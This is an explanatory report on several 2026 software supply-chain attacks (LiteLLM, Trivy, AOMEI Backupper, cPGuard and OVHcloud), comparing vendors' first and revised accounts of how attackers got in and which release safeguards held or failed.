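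LiteLLM replaced its credentials and compared its previous 20 PyPI releases with the source code, finding no sign of tampering. It resumed publishing on 30 March from a rebuilt pipeline with isolated environments.

### The stolen archive in August

In August, CloudSEK published a searchable list of more than 2,500 companies whose data it had found among files stolen in the campaign. It announced that the attack had potentially exposed 434,000 build pipelines, but The Hacker News established that this was a count of captured files and related events. CloudSEK said one file corresponds roughly to one run of a build job, so a project that builds its software 50 times a day could account for hundreds of files.

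Hudson Rock's *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) describes a 153-gigabyte archive containing 433,909 files. The company matched 118,829 records from build machines to 2,488 corporate domains. These totals are so close to CloudSEK's that both companies probably studied the same material. Their agreement is therefore better evidence for the size of the archive than for the number of victims.

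Kurmi (2026) analysed CloudSEK's list in *Team PCP Stole 78,330 Secrets From 2,186 Organizations*, written for StepSecurity, a company that protects build pipelines. The number of organisations in the title is lower than CloudSEK's, and Kurmi does not explain why. One possible reason is that CloudSEK also lists organisations for which it counted no secrets. Volkswagen, for example, has 2,242 runs and no secrets but is marked as a high-confidence match. The rating measures CloudSEK's confidence that the files belong to an organisation, not whether attackers broke into it.

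Even finding a file's owner can be difficult. In one case Hudson Rock examined, the programmer's email address belonged to the radio company SiriusXM, but the servers named in the file belonged to AdsWizz, one of its subsidiaries. A warning sent to the email domain might have reached the wrong security team. Other files contained working passwords but no company name, email address or server that could identify an owner. To reduce the risk of naming the wrong owner, CloudSEK checked ownership in two separate ways and withheld a result if they disagreed.

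### Victims that belong to more than one attack

Both companies presented the archive as the result of the LiteLLM attack. According to Corgea (2026), the security company SOCRadar objected in SecurityWeek that many of the organisations had probably lost their data earlier, through Trivy. The dates support this, since Kurmi's analysis covers thefts from 19 to 24 March and the malicious LiteLLM versions appeared only on 24 March. CloudSEK also lists data stolen through Trivy and Checkmarx's scanner KICS among its sources.

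The altered Trivy releases were also available for longer than the altered LiteLLM releases, which were on PyPI for about two and a half hours. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warns customers about Trivy images downloaded between 18:24 on 19 March and 01:36 on 23 March. But no published breakdown shows how much of the archive came through each tool.

Hudson Rock's first report listed Cisco among the companies affected by the LiteLLM hack and said the attackers had captured data whenever a machine ran the malicious LiteLLM package. The follow-up, *From CI Pipeline to Ransomware & Breaches*, points to Trivy instead, with a record from a Cisco build machine that contains the path of the compromised Trivy action. The EU's cybersecurity service, CERT-EU, also concluded with high confidence that attackers had reached a European Commission cloud account through Trivy. They took about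 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data from the account.

Mercor, by contrast, attributes its breach to LiteLLM. The start-up recruits experts to help produce training data for AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. It told Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack, which does not mean that thousands of companies have traced breaches to LiteLLM.

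Many organisations will not be able to tell from the contents of a stolen file which attack it came from. Suppose a company's build job ran the altered Trivy on 19 March and installed LiteLLM 1.82.8 on 24 March. Both malicious programs would have copied the same cloud key. If someone used that key on 2 April, the cloud provider's log would show the use but not which theft made it possible. A dated build log could rule out LiteLLM if the attackers captured the file before 10:39 on 24 March. The company could also check when it created the key, since a key created on 21 March could not have been stolen on 19 March.

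A third possibility is that the attackers got in with credentials stolen from another company, as they apparently did at BerriAI. In that case, the victim might find neither malicious package on its computers. The attackers also took credentials from Telnyx's systems, then used its Python package to attack others.

How the incident is labelled affects how companies respond. Hudson Rock's first report advised companies to look for the two LiteLLM versions and review their cloud logs from 24 March. A company whose keys were stolen through Trivy on 19 March could have followed this advice, found neither version and missed five days of possible misuse. Kurmi recommends starting the review at 19 March, which covers both attacks.

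The FBI warned in July that criminals were likely to use the stolen credentials well after the theft. TechRadar reports that when the researcher Kevin Beaumont tested some of the leaked keys in August, they still worked, although their owner insisted it had rotated them.

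## LiteLLM in October 2026, a first explanation that had to be replaced

On 21 October 2026, another malicious LiteLLM version, 1.107.0, appeared on PyPI. In the March attack, the attackers had probably uploaded their files directly with stolen credentials, but this time LiteLLM's own release pipeline built, signed and published the malicious version. That evening, the company explained how it thought attackers had gained control of the pipeline. Two days later it replaced that explanation with a different one, but left the first online, so outsiders can compare the two.

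### The safeguards added after March

After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process so that a thief could no longer publish with one stolen token. *LiteLLM*, in the German trade magazine IT-Administrator, lists the main changes. Releases ran from a private repository, separate from the public source code, and reached PyPI through trusted publishing. LiteLLM signed its container images and made their tags unchangeable, so nobody could point an old version number at new contents. An engineer could start a release, but a special account had to approve it, and that account worked only on one laptop in the office.

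The laptop rule was probably the hardest to defeat remotely, because someone who had stolen an engineer's credentials could start a release but would still need the laptop to finish it. At the start of the week of the attack, however, LiteLLM temporarily relaxed the rule and allowed any two engineers to start and approve a release between them. It did this to ship bug fixes more often, including fixes for older versions that customers still used.

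### Under two hours on PyPI

| Time on 21 October (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:39 | Version 1.107.0 appears on PyPI |
| 11:46 | The malicious container images become available |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM learns of the release |
| 13:20 to 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the package |
| 13:41 | The security company Socket publishes an alert |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing the container images |
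| About 16:10 | The attacker is testing stolen cloud credentials |
| 20:30 | LiteLLM says it believes it has identified the attack chain |

Wiz puts the quarantine at 13:20, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026), and LiteLLM puts it at 13:23. Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) therefore appeared after the PyPI download had stopped but while some images were still available. The images took longer to remove because it was early morning in California and LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to its Docker account.

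As with the second March version, the malicious code ran whenever Python started. It collected cloud credentials, developers' keys and the login files of AI programming tools, and it searched the LiteLLM database for the keys to model providers. A second component checked every hour for further code to run. The consulting firm Ankura (2026) reports that researchers saw only test values in the file that controlled this component before GitHub removed it.

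Wiz estimated that the malicious version was downloaded about 49,000 times. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) cites Socket's estimate of 23 million LiteLLM downloads a week, or roughly 230,000 for all versions during the 101 minutes before the quarantine. The malicious version would then account for about a fifth of downloads in that period, whereas PyPI had estimated in March that 40 to 50% of installations fetched the newest version. Perhaps more users had started to fix their versions or delay new ones, but the figures come from different sources and the download rate varies during the day, so the comparison is only suggestive. The number of affected organisations is also unknown. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reported on 26 October that none had publicly confirmed a breach, although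 about four and a half hours after the upload the attacker had begun testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models each account could use.

On the day of the attack, the Japanese company GMO Flatt Security compared the source code under LiteLLM's version tag on GitHub with the package on PyPI. It found three files in the package that were not in the source, according to @IT's *Pythonを起動するだけで認証情報が盗まれる LiteLLMに混入した悪性コードの正体* (2026). The official source was therefore clean, and the package had been altered somewhere between the source and PyPI.

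The build records for the container image listed the source repository as Berri-AI/litellm, but the real one is BerriAI/litellm, without the hyphen. The attacker had created a lookalike repository and pointed the genuine release job at it, so the job built the image from the wrong code.

### The explanation of 21 October

To redirect the job, the attacker needed access to LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, the shared account that holds its repositories. LiteLLM found that someone had used three engineers' accounts, apparently with stolen GitHub CLI OAuth tokens. GitHub's command-line program stores such a token so that the user doesn't have to log in again for every command. As the company then understood it, the attacker changed the pipeline and started the release from one account, approved it from a second and deleted the workflow records from a third.

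LiteLLM first concluded that the attacker had probably read all three tokens in the logs of one internal system, a copy of its own gateway that was reachable from the internet. Investigators had found an unexpected user account with an innocuous name on that gateway. LiteLLM had also observed that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, sometimes includes the user's GitHub token in the body of a response, so a gateway that logs response bodies would record the token. LiteLLM had not confirmed how the attacker got in, but said it "currently" suspected a recently patched vulnerability.

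The theory was plausible. In March the company had reported a bug that could write users' authorisation headers to LiteLLM's logs in plain text. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* also described two flaws in the gateway that Check Point had studied, one of which let any user with an account take it over. But version 1.83.9 included fixes for both, many releases before 1.107.0, so an attacker could have used them only if LiteLLM's internal gateway was badly out of date. The company may have had another flaw in mind.

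According to Help Net Security, the first explanation combined an unknown account, a known way for tokens to reach logs, and three stolen tokens. Each was observed or reasonably inferred from an observation, but none showed the attacker reading a token from the logs. The evidence showed only that the attacker could have done so, much as it did for the Trivy explanation in March.

### The explanation of 23 October

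Two days later, Oliver Jensen, LiteLLM's director of security, and his colleague Wang (2026) published a different chain in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* and called it the canonical account.

The incident began on 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM committed a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to a deployment of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool that let AI agents write code and propose changes on GitHub. LiteLLM quickly noticed the mistake, overwrote the commit and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but it never revoked the master key.

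The Agent Platform needed a GitHub token to open pull requests. LiteLLM had given it the command-line token of an owner of its GitHub organisation, rather than creating a separate account with few permissions. On 10 October the attacker used the master key to enter the platform and copied the token, which gave them control over every repository. GitHub asks owners to confirm their identity again before certain sensitive actions, but not for requests made with a command-line token.

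The attacker used the owner's token to add workflows to branches of internal repositories. The workflows collected whatever secrets the build jobs could reach, including the command-line tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights. They also collected tokens for several other internal systems, where the attacker looked mainly for keys to AI model providers.

| | Explanation of 21 October | Explanation of 23 October |
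|---|---|---|
| System entered first | An internal copy of the LiteLLM gateway | A deployment of the Agent Platform |
| Way in | A recently patched flaw, suspected | A master key published on 27 May |
| Source of the owner's token | The gateway's logs | The Agent Platform |
| Source of the two engineers' tokens | The same logs | Build jobs in internal repositories |
| LiteLLM's confidence | "We believe" | "Confidently assert" |

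Jensen and Wang describe the attacker's actions without quoting the log entries behind them, and they do not say which discovery overturned the first theory. The most likely candidate is the workflows on the internal branches. The first theory required three people's tokens to have leaked into the same logs. In the second, the attacker started with only one token and collected the others through commits, which stay in a repository's history unless someone removes them. Once investigators had found those commits, they could explain the theft of the two engineers' tokens without involving the gateway, and could ask how the attacker had got permission to make the commits.

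The unexpected account on the gateway fits both explanations. An attacker who already held tokens for LiteLLM's internal systems could have created it after 10 October, which would make it a result of the break-in rather than the way in. Jensen and Wang do not discuss the account in their narrative, so this is a guess. A strange account on an exposed server is easy to find and looks like the start of an attack, which may be why LiteLLM settled on that explanation within nine hours of the upload.

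LiteLLM had known about the leaked key since May. If the company believed it had dealt with the leak, it had little reason to suspect the key in October. An investigator could guard against this by testing every secret the company has recorded as exposed in the past year, including those marked as closed. Each test takes a few minutes, and at LiteLLM it would have shown that the master key still worked.

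### What the mistake could have cost

If LiteLLM had acted only on its first explanation, it would have updated the gateway, cleaned up the logs and replaced the three stolen tokens, but the master key would still have opened the Agent Platform. If LiteLLM had then put a new owner's token there so the agents could keep working, the attacker could have copied that one too.

The company's actual response was much broader. It blocked new images from its public registries and removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account it was sure the attacker had not touched. It then assumed that every token, key and login belonging to the organisation had leaked, and by 23 October it was revoking all of them, including those for outside suppliers' systems. These measures did not depend on knowing how the attacker got in, so the mistaken theory probably did little harm to the repair.

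The first explanation also spread to other sites. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a Korean summary on a PyTorch forum, repeated it at 04:30 UTC on 23 October, less than 17 hours before LiteLLM replaced it. IT-Administrator's article also describes the tokens in the logs. Checking their own logs for tokens did readers of these reports no harm, and LiteLLM's observation about Claude Code may well be correct even though this attacker obtained the tokens elsewhere. But readers who did only that might not have looked for old keys in public repositories, which the second explanation calls for.

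### The deleted workflow logs

A workflow log records what an automated job did, including the code it fetched and the commands it ran. The attacker deleted these logs for the staging pipeline, where LiteLLM tests a release, and the production pipeline, which publishes it. Investigators lost the most direct record of how version 1.107.0 was produced, and Help Net Security reports that the deletion limited the logs available to them.

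They could work out part of what happened from other evidence. The build record inside the container image named the lookalike repository, and the comparison with the official source showed which files the attacker had added. The attacker had carried out the deletion from an engineer's account, which revealed that the account was compromised. GitHub also keeps an audit log of administrative actions, separate from the workflow logs. Jensen and Wang believe the attacker used several identities partly to avoid conspicuous entries in the audit log.

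These sources provide better evidence of who acted and what came out than of what happened in between. A deleted log might have shown whether the attacker tested the release first, or whether the job also read secrets. Without it, the safest assumption is that the job exposed every secret it could access, which means replacing more credentials.

A later campaign, with no known connection to LiteLLM, often left almost no evidence. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) describes an attacker who, from 10 November, used stolen GitHub credentials to add secret-stealing code to tens of thousands of repositories. The attacker reversed each change within a minute, then deleted the workflow run and its logs. GitHub numbers runs in order, so often the only trace was a skipped number in the run history, which shows the owner that a job ran but not what it did. Anyone who obtains an owner's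 token can delete records on GitHub, so a project that wants to keep its workflow logs has to copy them somewhere else while the jobs are running.

### Eleven days or 147

As far as LiteLLM knows, the attacker first used the master key 136 days after it was published. The malicious release followed 11 days later.

The attacker got in on 10 October, and LiteLLM discovered the release 11 days later, on 21 October. Even logs kept for only two weeks would have recorded the attacker's arrival, provided LiteLLM saved them within three days of the discovery. SolarWinds would have needed nearly two years of logs. LiteLLM's investigators therefore had a good chance of finding the entry point, and the retention limit introduced earlier does not explain why their first answer was wrong.

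Showing that nobody had used the key before 10 October is much harder, because LiteLLM would need complete access records for the Agent Platform from 27 May onwards. If the platform kept its logs for 90 days, for example, the oldest entry on the day of discovery would date from 23 July, and the logs would not show any use of the key in the 57 days before that. "First known use" is therefore a more careful description of 10 October than "first use".

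The difference affects LiteLLM's statement that all earlier versions were safe, because if someone copied the owner's token in June, they could have tampered with any release since. LiteLLM can check this without old login records by comparing earlier packages with the official source, as it did for 20 releases after the March attack.

The evidence of the leak probably outlasted any login records. Git, the system in which GitHub stores code, keeps earlier versions of files, and overwriting a commit does not reliably remove it. Jensen and Wang link to the commit with the configuration file, so it was apparently still retrievable almost five months later. This helped them document the leak, but it could also help an attacker. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos* (2026) describes malicious code that Socket discovered in October. The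 code searched the full history of repositories for secrets that their owners had already deleted from the current files. This campaign has no known link to LiteLLM either. Someone could have copied the master key on the day of the leak and waited, or found it in the history months later, and only revoking the key would have protected LiteLLM in both cases.

### How each safeguard fared

| Safeguard | What happened | Result |
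|---|---|---|
| Revocation of exposed secrets | LiteLLM listed the master key but did not revoke it | Failed before the attack |
| GitHub's identity checks for owners | The owner's command-line token was exempt | Bypassed |
| Restricted approvals on the release repository | The attacker proposed a change and could not get it approved | Held at first, then overridden with the owner's token |
| Branch protection | The attacker switched it off with the owner's token | Overridden |
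| Approval from the office laptop | LiteLLM had relaxed the rule that week | Not in force |
| Approval by a second engineer | The attacker approved the release with another stolen token | Bypassed |
| Trusted publishing | PyPI accepted an upload from the genuine release job | Bypassed |
| Signed images | The pipeline signed the malicious images | Bypassed |
| Unchangeable image tags | Older versions stayed clean, but new images under "latest" were malicious | Held for older versions only |
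| Build record for the image | It correctly named the lookalike repository | Held, but did not block the release |
| Workflow logs | The attacker deleted them | Overridden |
| Private registry for enterprise customers | It never carried the malicious version | Held |

The restricted approvals worked better than the other safeguards that the attacker confronted directly. The attacker already had tokens from several engineers, but their first attempt to change the release repository, a proposal that looked legitimate, failed. They then used the owner's token to remove the restrictions and force the change through, which Jensen and Wang call the noisier approach.

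It was noisy only in that it left conspicuous entries in the audit log. LiteLLM learned of the attack after the malicious version had reached PyPI, so if the attacker's removal of the restrictions triggered an alert, nobody acted on it in time. A project that rarely changes its branch protection could treat any change as an emergency and stop releases until someone has confirmed it by phone.

Trusted publishing had fixed the weakness from March, since there was no longer a stored PyPI token to steal. It didn't help here because the attacker controlled the job that PyPI trusted. The signature on the images didn't help either, for the same reason. The TanStack case was similar in both respects, except that the attacker there had to get code into the release job through a cache, while here an owner's token let them rewrite the job.

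The TanStack packages came from the expected repository, whereas the LiteLLM image's build record named one that a user could have recognised as wrong. A person might easily overlook the one-hyphen difference, but an installation tool that required the source to be BerriAI/litellm could have rejected the image.

Help Net Security lists four tags that served the malicious build. Three of them, "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable", normally move to a new image at each release, so LiteLLM's rule against changing tags can hardly have applied to them. The rule protected people who had chosen an older version number, but people who asked for the newest image received the malicious one.

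### Which weak point deserves the name

The Tech Trenches newsletter article *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* identifies three weaknesses: the master key, the owner's token and the relaxed approval rule. The secrets in the internal build jobs are a fourth.

Most headline writers named the master key as the weak point, and there is a good case for that. The attacker used it to enter the first system, and revoking it at any time between 27 May and 10 October would have stopped this attacker from entering that way. LiteLLM had already identified the problem and decided on the right repair. Jensen and Wang present the incident as an example of the danger of "failing to rotate a potentially exposed key". If the Trivy explanation for the March attack is correct, Aqua Security's incomplete credential rotation made that attack possible, and this was the second time in a year that an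 unfinished repair had led to malicious LiteLLM releases.

The owner's token, not the key, is the better explanation for why access to an experimental tool was enough to take over the whole company's code. If the Agent Platform had used a separate account that could only add branches and open pull requests, the attacker might still have used it to run workflows that collected the two engineers' tokens. But the attacker already had several engineers' tokens when they tried and failed to change the release repository, and without the owner's powers they could not have switched off the restrictions. They could have stolen a good deal from LiteLLM's build jobs, but would have needed another way to publish through its pipeline.

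Whether the attacker got in through a flaw in the gateway or with a leaked key, they found the owner's token, which had complete control over the organisation, on a system that outsiders could reach. Limiting the token's powers would have helped in either case, while revoking the master key helps only if LiteLLM's second explanation, the leaked key, is right. A company that is still unsure how an attacker got in should probably start with fixes that would help whichever explanation is right.

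The relaxed approval rule is the least convincing explanation. LiteLLM changed the rule only days before the attack, but Jensen and Wang argue that an attacker with an owner's token could have relaxed or removed it anyway. They have an interest in saying so, since their company made the decision, but the argument is convincing because the attacker did remove other restrictions with the same token. Still, removing this one would have left another conspicuous entry in the audit log and given LiteLLM one more chance to notice. The attacker had access to the repositories from 10 October and could have seen the change, but it is unclear whether they knew about it and timed the release to use it.

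The secrets in the build jobs gave the attacker the extra identities needed to approve their own release. The owner's token alone would have been enough for the attack, but these secrets made it harder to notice. LiteLLM had already learned in March how much a single job could expose. It isolated the release environment afterwards, but build jobs in its internal repositories could evidently still reach powerful tokens.

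The attacker therefore got in through the master key and could publish because of the owner's token. If a post-mortem could name only one weak point, the token would be the stronger choice, because it turned a leak from an experimental project into a malicious release. But revoking the key, which was already on somebody's to-do list, would have been much quicker.

### Revisions after 23 October

LiteLLM has left the mistaken assumptions in its first post, with a note dated 23 October that some of them were inaccurate or incomplete. It did change the opening, which Help Net Security quoted on 22 October as dating the compromise to 4:00 AM PST (12:00 UTC), 21 minutes after the package appeared on PyPI. The post now gives the time only as early morning. Anyone who searched their records from 4:00 AM PST should repeat the search using the UTC times.

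LiteLLM updated the post twice more. It had replaced its image-signing key on 23 October, and on 30 October it reported that GitHub now showed the commit with the new key as verified. It also published the key's fingerprint, a short code for checking that a key is the right one. Users had reason to want this confirmation, because an intruder who controlled the repositories could also have announced a new signing key.

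On 15 November LiteLLM said it had stopped using a stored signing key, starting with a test version of 1.111.0. It now uses Sigstore's short-lived certificates, described earlier. This removes a secret that someone could steal, but it would not have prevented the October attack, in which the genuine release job did the signing.

On 27 October, LiteLLM (2026) also announced a private registry that will deliver fixes for the most severe vulnerabilities to organisations before the public release, because it says attackers with AI agents can quickly use a published fix to work out how to exploit the flaw. The registry would address the kind of attack LiteLLM had suspected on 21 October, but it would not help against a leaked key.

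In a later post, *What we are changing after October 21*, Jensen and LiteLLM's chief executive, Krrish Dholakia, discuss why the work done after March did not prevent the second attack. LiteLLM still refers readers to the analysis of 23 October for the cause.

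## AOMEI, cPGuard and OVHcloud, three vendors and what they could establish

LiteLLM corrected its explanation within two days, probably because its repositories still contained the attacker's changes. Three other companies attacked in 2026 either had less evidence or have published less of it. All three are ordinary software vendors. AOMEI makes backup software, OPSShield makes the server security suite cPGuard, and OVHcloud rents out cloud computing. In each case somebody identified which stage the attacker had altered, but how the attacker got in remains partly or wholly unexplained.

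### Ten minutes at a time at AOMEI

AOMEI Backupper is a Windows program for backing up and copying disks, from a company registered in Hong Kong. It regularly checks AOMEI's servers for updates and promotional pop-ups. Two small configuration files control this exchange, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Tampered with AOMEI Backupper's Update Servers for Minutes* (2026). One lists the package to download and its checksum, and the other specifies what the pop-up service should display and run. The attackers edited both files on the server, so Backupper downloaded their package and ran it.

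Backupper verified the package's checksum, but it took the expected value from the same file that named the package, so the attackers only had to put a matching value in that file. Santharam, Kumar and Somasundaram (2026), in *AOMEI Backupper supply-chain compromise*, point out that the program authenticated neither configuration file. If AOMEI had signed them with a key stored away from the server, the attackers would have needed that key as well. The channel worked as AOMEI had designed it, and the attackers exploited none of the usual flaws, such as a memory error or a missing patch.

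Each time, the attackers restored the original files after five to ten minutes. Google's *Investigating Ephemeral Supply Chain Tampering* (2026), on a joint investigation with Mandiant, dates the campaign from April to July and says Google had never seen a supply-chain attack with such short windows. Researchers have confirmed three windows, the earliest in late May, and think there were probably more.

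| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 May, 05:40 to 05:50 UTC | First confirmed window |
| 7 June | A customer alerts the software company ManageEngine, which notifies AOMEI; AOMEI at first blames tampering in transit |
| 16 July, 08:33 to 08:39 UTC | ManageEngine catches AOMEI's servers delivering a malicious file; AOMEI says its initial review found no evidence of a breach |
| 17 July | Mandiant notifies AOMEI |
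| 20 July, 10:35 to 10:40 UTC | Google and Mandiant capture a third window |
| 29 July | AOMEI says it has taken corrective action |
| Mid-October | Google and ManageEngine publish their findings |
| 20 October | AOMEI confirms that attackers altered files on its update servers |

### The argument from two unrelated customers

ManageEngine's security software records what programs do on its customers' computers. On 28 May it logged Backupper installing Radmin, a commercial remote-control tool, at two organisations in different countries. Help Net Security's *AOMEI Backupper servers hijacked for minutes at a time to push backdoor* reports that both organisations were running the security software in audit mode, so it didn't block the installation.

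When one of them raised the alert ten days later, the malicious program had already deleted itself. VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for scanning, had no match for its hash. With no file to examine, ManageEngine's researchers had to rely on the log of what had happened on the two machines.

The log showed that Backupper had unpacked an archive containing the malicious program into a temporary folder and moved the contents to the folder where it keeps its pop-up pages, as it does with AOMEI's genuine material. AOMEI's notification service had then started the program from there. If other malware had planted the file, the log should have shown a different program writing it, so Santharam and colleagues concluded that the file had come through AOMEI's own delivery channel.

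That left AOMEI's explanation that someone had changed the content on its way to the customer. ManageEngine rejected it because both computers had used HTTPS, the encrypted web protocol, to fetch the content from addresses belonging to AOMEI. The computers had also used unrelated networks, and their two organisations shared no infrastructure, administrators or suppliers.

HTTPS normally prevents anyone along the route from changing a file unnoticed, unless they have a certificate that the receiving program accepts as AOMEI's. If Backupper checked certificates carelessly, an attacker on one customer's network could have altered the file there. But the same attacker would also have needed access to a second network, in another country, at about the same time. A single change at AOMEI's end explains both infections. If only one customer had been affected, ManageEngine would have found it much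 harder to rule out a local intruder.

Evidence from the two computers was not enough to establish exactly where at AOMEI's end the change took place. ManageEngine placed it "within the vendor-hosted delivery path", which could also include a hosting company or a delivery network that keeps copies of a vendor's files closer to users. Google says more specifically that the attackers altered files on AOMEI's origin servers, which hold the master copies.

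### Catching the server in the act

After the first alert, ManageEngine requested the same files from AOMEI and received only clean ones. With windows this short, a clean result says very little. If someone checks at a regular interval, and the attackers' timing has nothing to do with the checks, then:

chance of catching a window = length of the window ÷ time between checks

Regular checks are certain to catch a window that lasts at least as long as the interval between them. An hourly check had about a 17% chance of catching the ten-minute window in May, 10% for the six-minute window on 16 July and 8% for the five-minute window on 20 July. The chance of catching at least one of the three was 31% with an hourly check and about 1.5% with a daily one. Being sure of catching all three required checking at least every five minutes.

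The researchers later found a copy of the program on VirusTotal by searching for a product name inside it, and confirmed that it was malicious. They then began monitoring AOMEI's servers continuously, and on 16 July they received a malicious version that disappeared a few minutes later. This was stronger evidence than the log from May, because they had requested the file themselves and no customer's computer was involved. Google and Mandiant's capture four days later makes an error in ManageEngine's setup very unlikely.

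AOMEI's reply that it had found no evidence of a breach may have been honest. If its staff mainly inspected the files on the server, they would have seen the restored originals, just as ManageEngine did in June. But the owner of a server can also look at logins and file changes, which outsiders can't see. By mid-July ManageEngine could tell AOMEI almost to the minute when a file had changed, so staff could have checked who was logged in at that moment, if the server kept such records.

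The capture on 20 July also shows that the attackers could still alter the files more than six weeks after AOMEI's first warning. Martin and Greig (2026), in *AOMEI yet to notify customers after hackers hijacked its software updates*, report that AOMEI said it investigated after that warning and made some corrections. Those corrections evidently did not remove the attackers' access. A vendor that believes someone is tampering with its files in transit has little reason to search its own servers for an intruder, so the mistaken explanation may have done more harm here than at LiteLLM, which replaced all its credentials anyway.

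By October AOMEI had accepted that the change took place on its own servers, but how the attackers got in was still unknown. According to ilsoftware.it's *AOMEI Backupper compromesso*, Google and Mandiant have not publicly established whether the attackers used stolen credentials, a flaw in the servers or something else. A malicious file downloaded from outside can prove that a server delivered it, but it doesn't show how the attackers got into the server. AOMEI told reporters that its chief technology officer was leading an investigation.

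### Who was affected at AOMEI

By 20 October AOMEI had not identified or notified the infected customers. The three confirmed windows add up to 21 minutes. If AOMEI still has its web server logs from May and July, it could list the IP addresses that downloaded the altered files in those minutes and try to match them to customers. The list would miss downloads during any window that nobody observed. It would also include some computers that were not infected, because the malicious program stopped if it located the computer in China, could not determine the location or detected certain security products.

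The victims Google identified were in 11 countries and included IT firms, telecommunications companies and universities. Google believes the attackers attacked whichever computers happened to check in. On 20 July they also used the pop-up channel to make computers send the logged-in user's password hash (a scrambled form of the password) to a server they controlled. This didn't require running a malicious program, so Help Net Security warns that a computer whose security software blocked the backdoor may still have exposed a credential.

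Reports differ on whether the attackers also targeted users of AnyViewer, AOMEI's remote-desktop program. Help Net Security says they did. The Hacker News says only that Google named AnyViewer as using the same update mechanism and that the detections Google described involved Backupper. Either way, AnyViewer's users have good reason to check their computers, because AOMEI's repairs to its servers did not remove the backdoor from computers that already had it.

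### From a free trial to a false update at cPGuard

OPSShield published a fairly detailed account within days of the attack on cPGuard, which runs on Linux web hosting servers. Help Net Security's *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers* gives the sequence of events. OPSShield says about ten hours passed between the first probe and the false update, so the attacker started at around 16:00 UTC on 1 November.

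| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 November, about 16:00 UTC | The attacker starts probing OPSShield's billing portal, registers under a false identity and installs a free trial of cPGuard to study how it contacts the licensing system |
| An hour and a half after the trial | The attacker sends specially crafted requests to the portal's callback pages |
| Minutes later | The attacker can run commands on the billing and licensing server, and begins to copy the records of about 7,900 customers |
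| 2 November, 02:04 to 02:09 UTC | The attacker uploads false updates, numbered 5.88.12 to 5.88.19 |
| The next 70 minutes or more | About 2,950 customer servers install the false update and run it with full administrator rights |

The update was a short script that collected password hashes, login keys, database passwords and the administrator's command history, and installed a backdoor. The attacker also copied three of OPSShield's cloud servers.

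OPSShield suggests that the attack was fast because the attackers used AI tools to find weak points and write custom programs. That is possible, but a skilled person with tools prepared in advance could also have done it in ten hours, and the published account contains no evidence that would distinguish the two explanations.

### Two gaps in OPSShield's account

OPSShield could not determine how the attacker had become able to run commands on the billing and licensing server. It knew when this happened, and that crafted requests had reached the callback pages a few minutes earlier. Callback pages receive automatic messages from other services, for example when a payment company reports that a customer has paid. But the server's logs did not contain the exact request that gave the attacker access. OPSShield had discovered the attack on the day of the upload, so the server had probably never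 recorded that request.

The company ruled out several routes of entry, including SSH (the usual way of logging in to a Linux server), the control panel, file transfer and API tokens. It then reviewed the portal's code, found two possible entry points and patched both. It also began checking components from other vendors line by line.

Patching both flaws was the right decision, but it does not show which one the attacker used, or whether they used a third that nobody has found. OPSShield is rebuilding the affected servers from clean images, which should remove anything the attacker left on them, but any remaining flaw in the portal's code would return when the company reinstalls the portal. The rebuilt servers will log requests in full, so if someone exploits such a flaw, OPSShield should be able to see how.

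It also could not say how the attacker had obtained the key to its update storage. Without that key, the break-in at the billing portal would have been only a theft of customer data. The key might have been on the billing server or on one of the three cloud servers that the attacker copied, since a copy of a server includes any secrets stored on it. But the copies could explain how the attacker got the key only if they were made before the updates were uploaded, and the published timeline doesn't show which happened first.

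A search for every place the key was stored, like the one at the invented firm earlier, could narrow down how it leaked, even without the missing request. Until OPSShield knows, a replacement key could leak the same way.

### How OPSShield's account changed

The Hacker News' *cPGuard Update Channel Hijacked to Backdoor Linux Servers and Collect Password Hashes* (2026), published on 3 November, gives an earlier version. Help Net Security's report reflects what the company learned afterwards.

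| | Account reported on 3 November | Later account |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the update system | Through compromised credentials | With a stolen storage key, after the break-in at the billing and licensing server |
| Servers that installed the update | No figure | About 2,950 |
| Destination of the stolen data | OPSShield's own licensing server | A server controlled by the attacker |
| Activity beyond the script | None found so far | The attacker logged in to some customers' servers by hand |
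| Advice on rebuilding | Not needed as a routine step | Rebuild those customers' servers from a backup made before 1 November |

The two statements about the stolen data may describe the same machine, because OPSShield owned the licensing server but the attacker could run commands on it for a time. If the data went somewhere else, OPSShield's first estimate of the damage is much less useful. OPSShield had counted 32 files, each belonging to one customer, that the attacker took from the licensing server, and it could not have counted files sent directly elsewhere. Even if the data did go to the licensing server, 32 was only the number of known thefts.

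The change in advice matters more to customers. Anyone who read only the first account would have installed the clean update, changed their passwords and keys, and thought they were done. That might not have been enough for a server the attacker had entered by hand, because a person with full rights can hide things that an automatic clean-up does not look for. OPSShield had said from the start that its findings and advice might change.

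Customers could check one useful piece of evidence themselves, cPGuard's update log. An entry for one of the eight false versions shows that the server installed it, but not that the script ran or that any data left the server. The absence of an entry is less reliable evidence, because a server without one may still have run the script, according to The Hacker News. The script had full administrator rights, so an attacker could in principle have edited the log.

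### Five replaced releases at OVHcloud

On 19 October 2026, an attacker replaced the downloadable files of OVHcloud's command-line tool, an open-source program that customers use to manage their cloud services. The malicious files were available for 94 minutes, from 14:47 to 16:21, until a customer reported the problem. Help Net Security's *Info-stealing malware slipped into OVHcloud CLI releases on GitHub* draws on posts by OVHcloud's chief executive, Octave Klaba, and on an analysis by OpenSourceMalware, a community project that tracks malicious packages.

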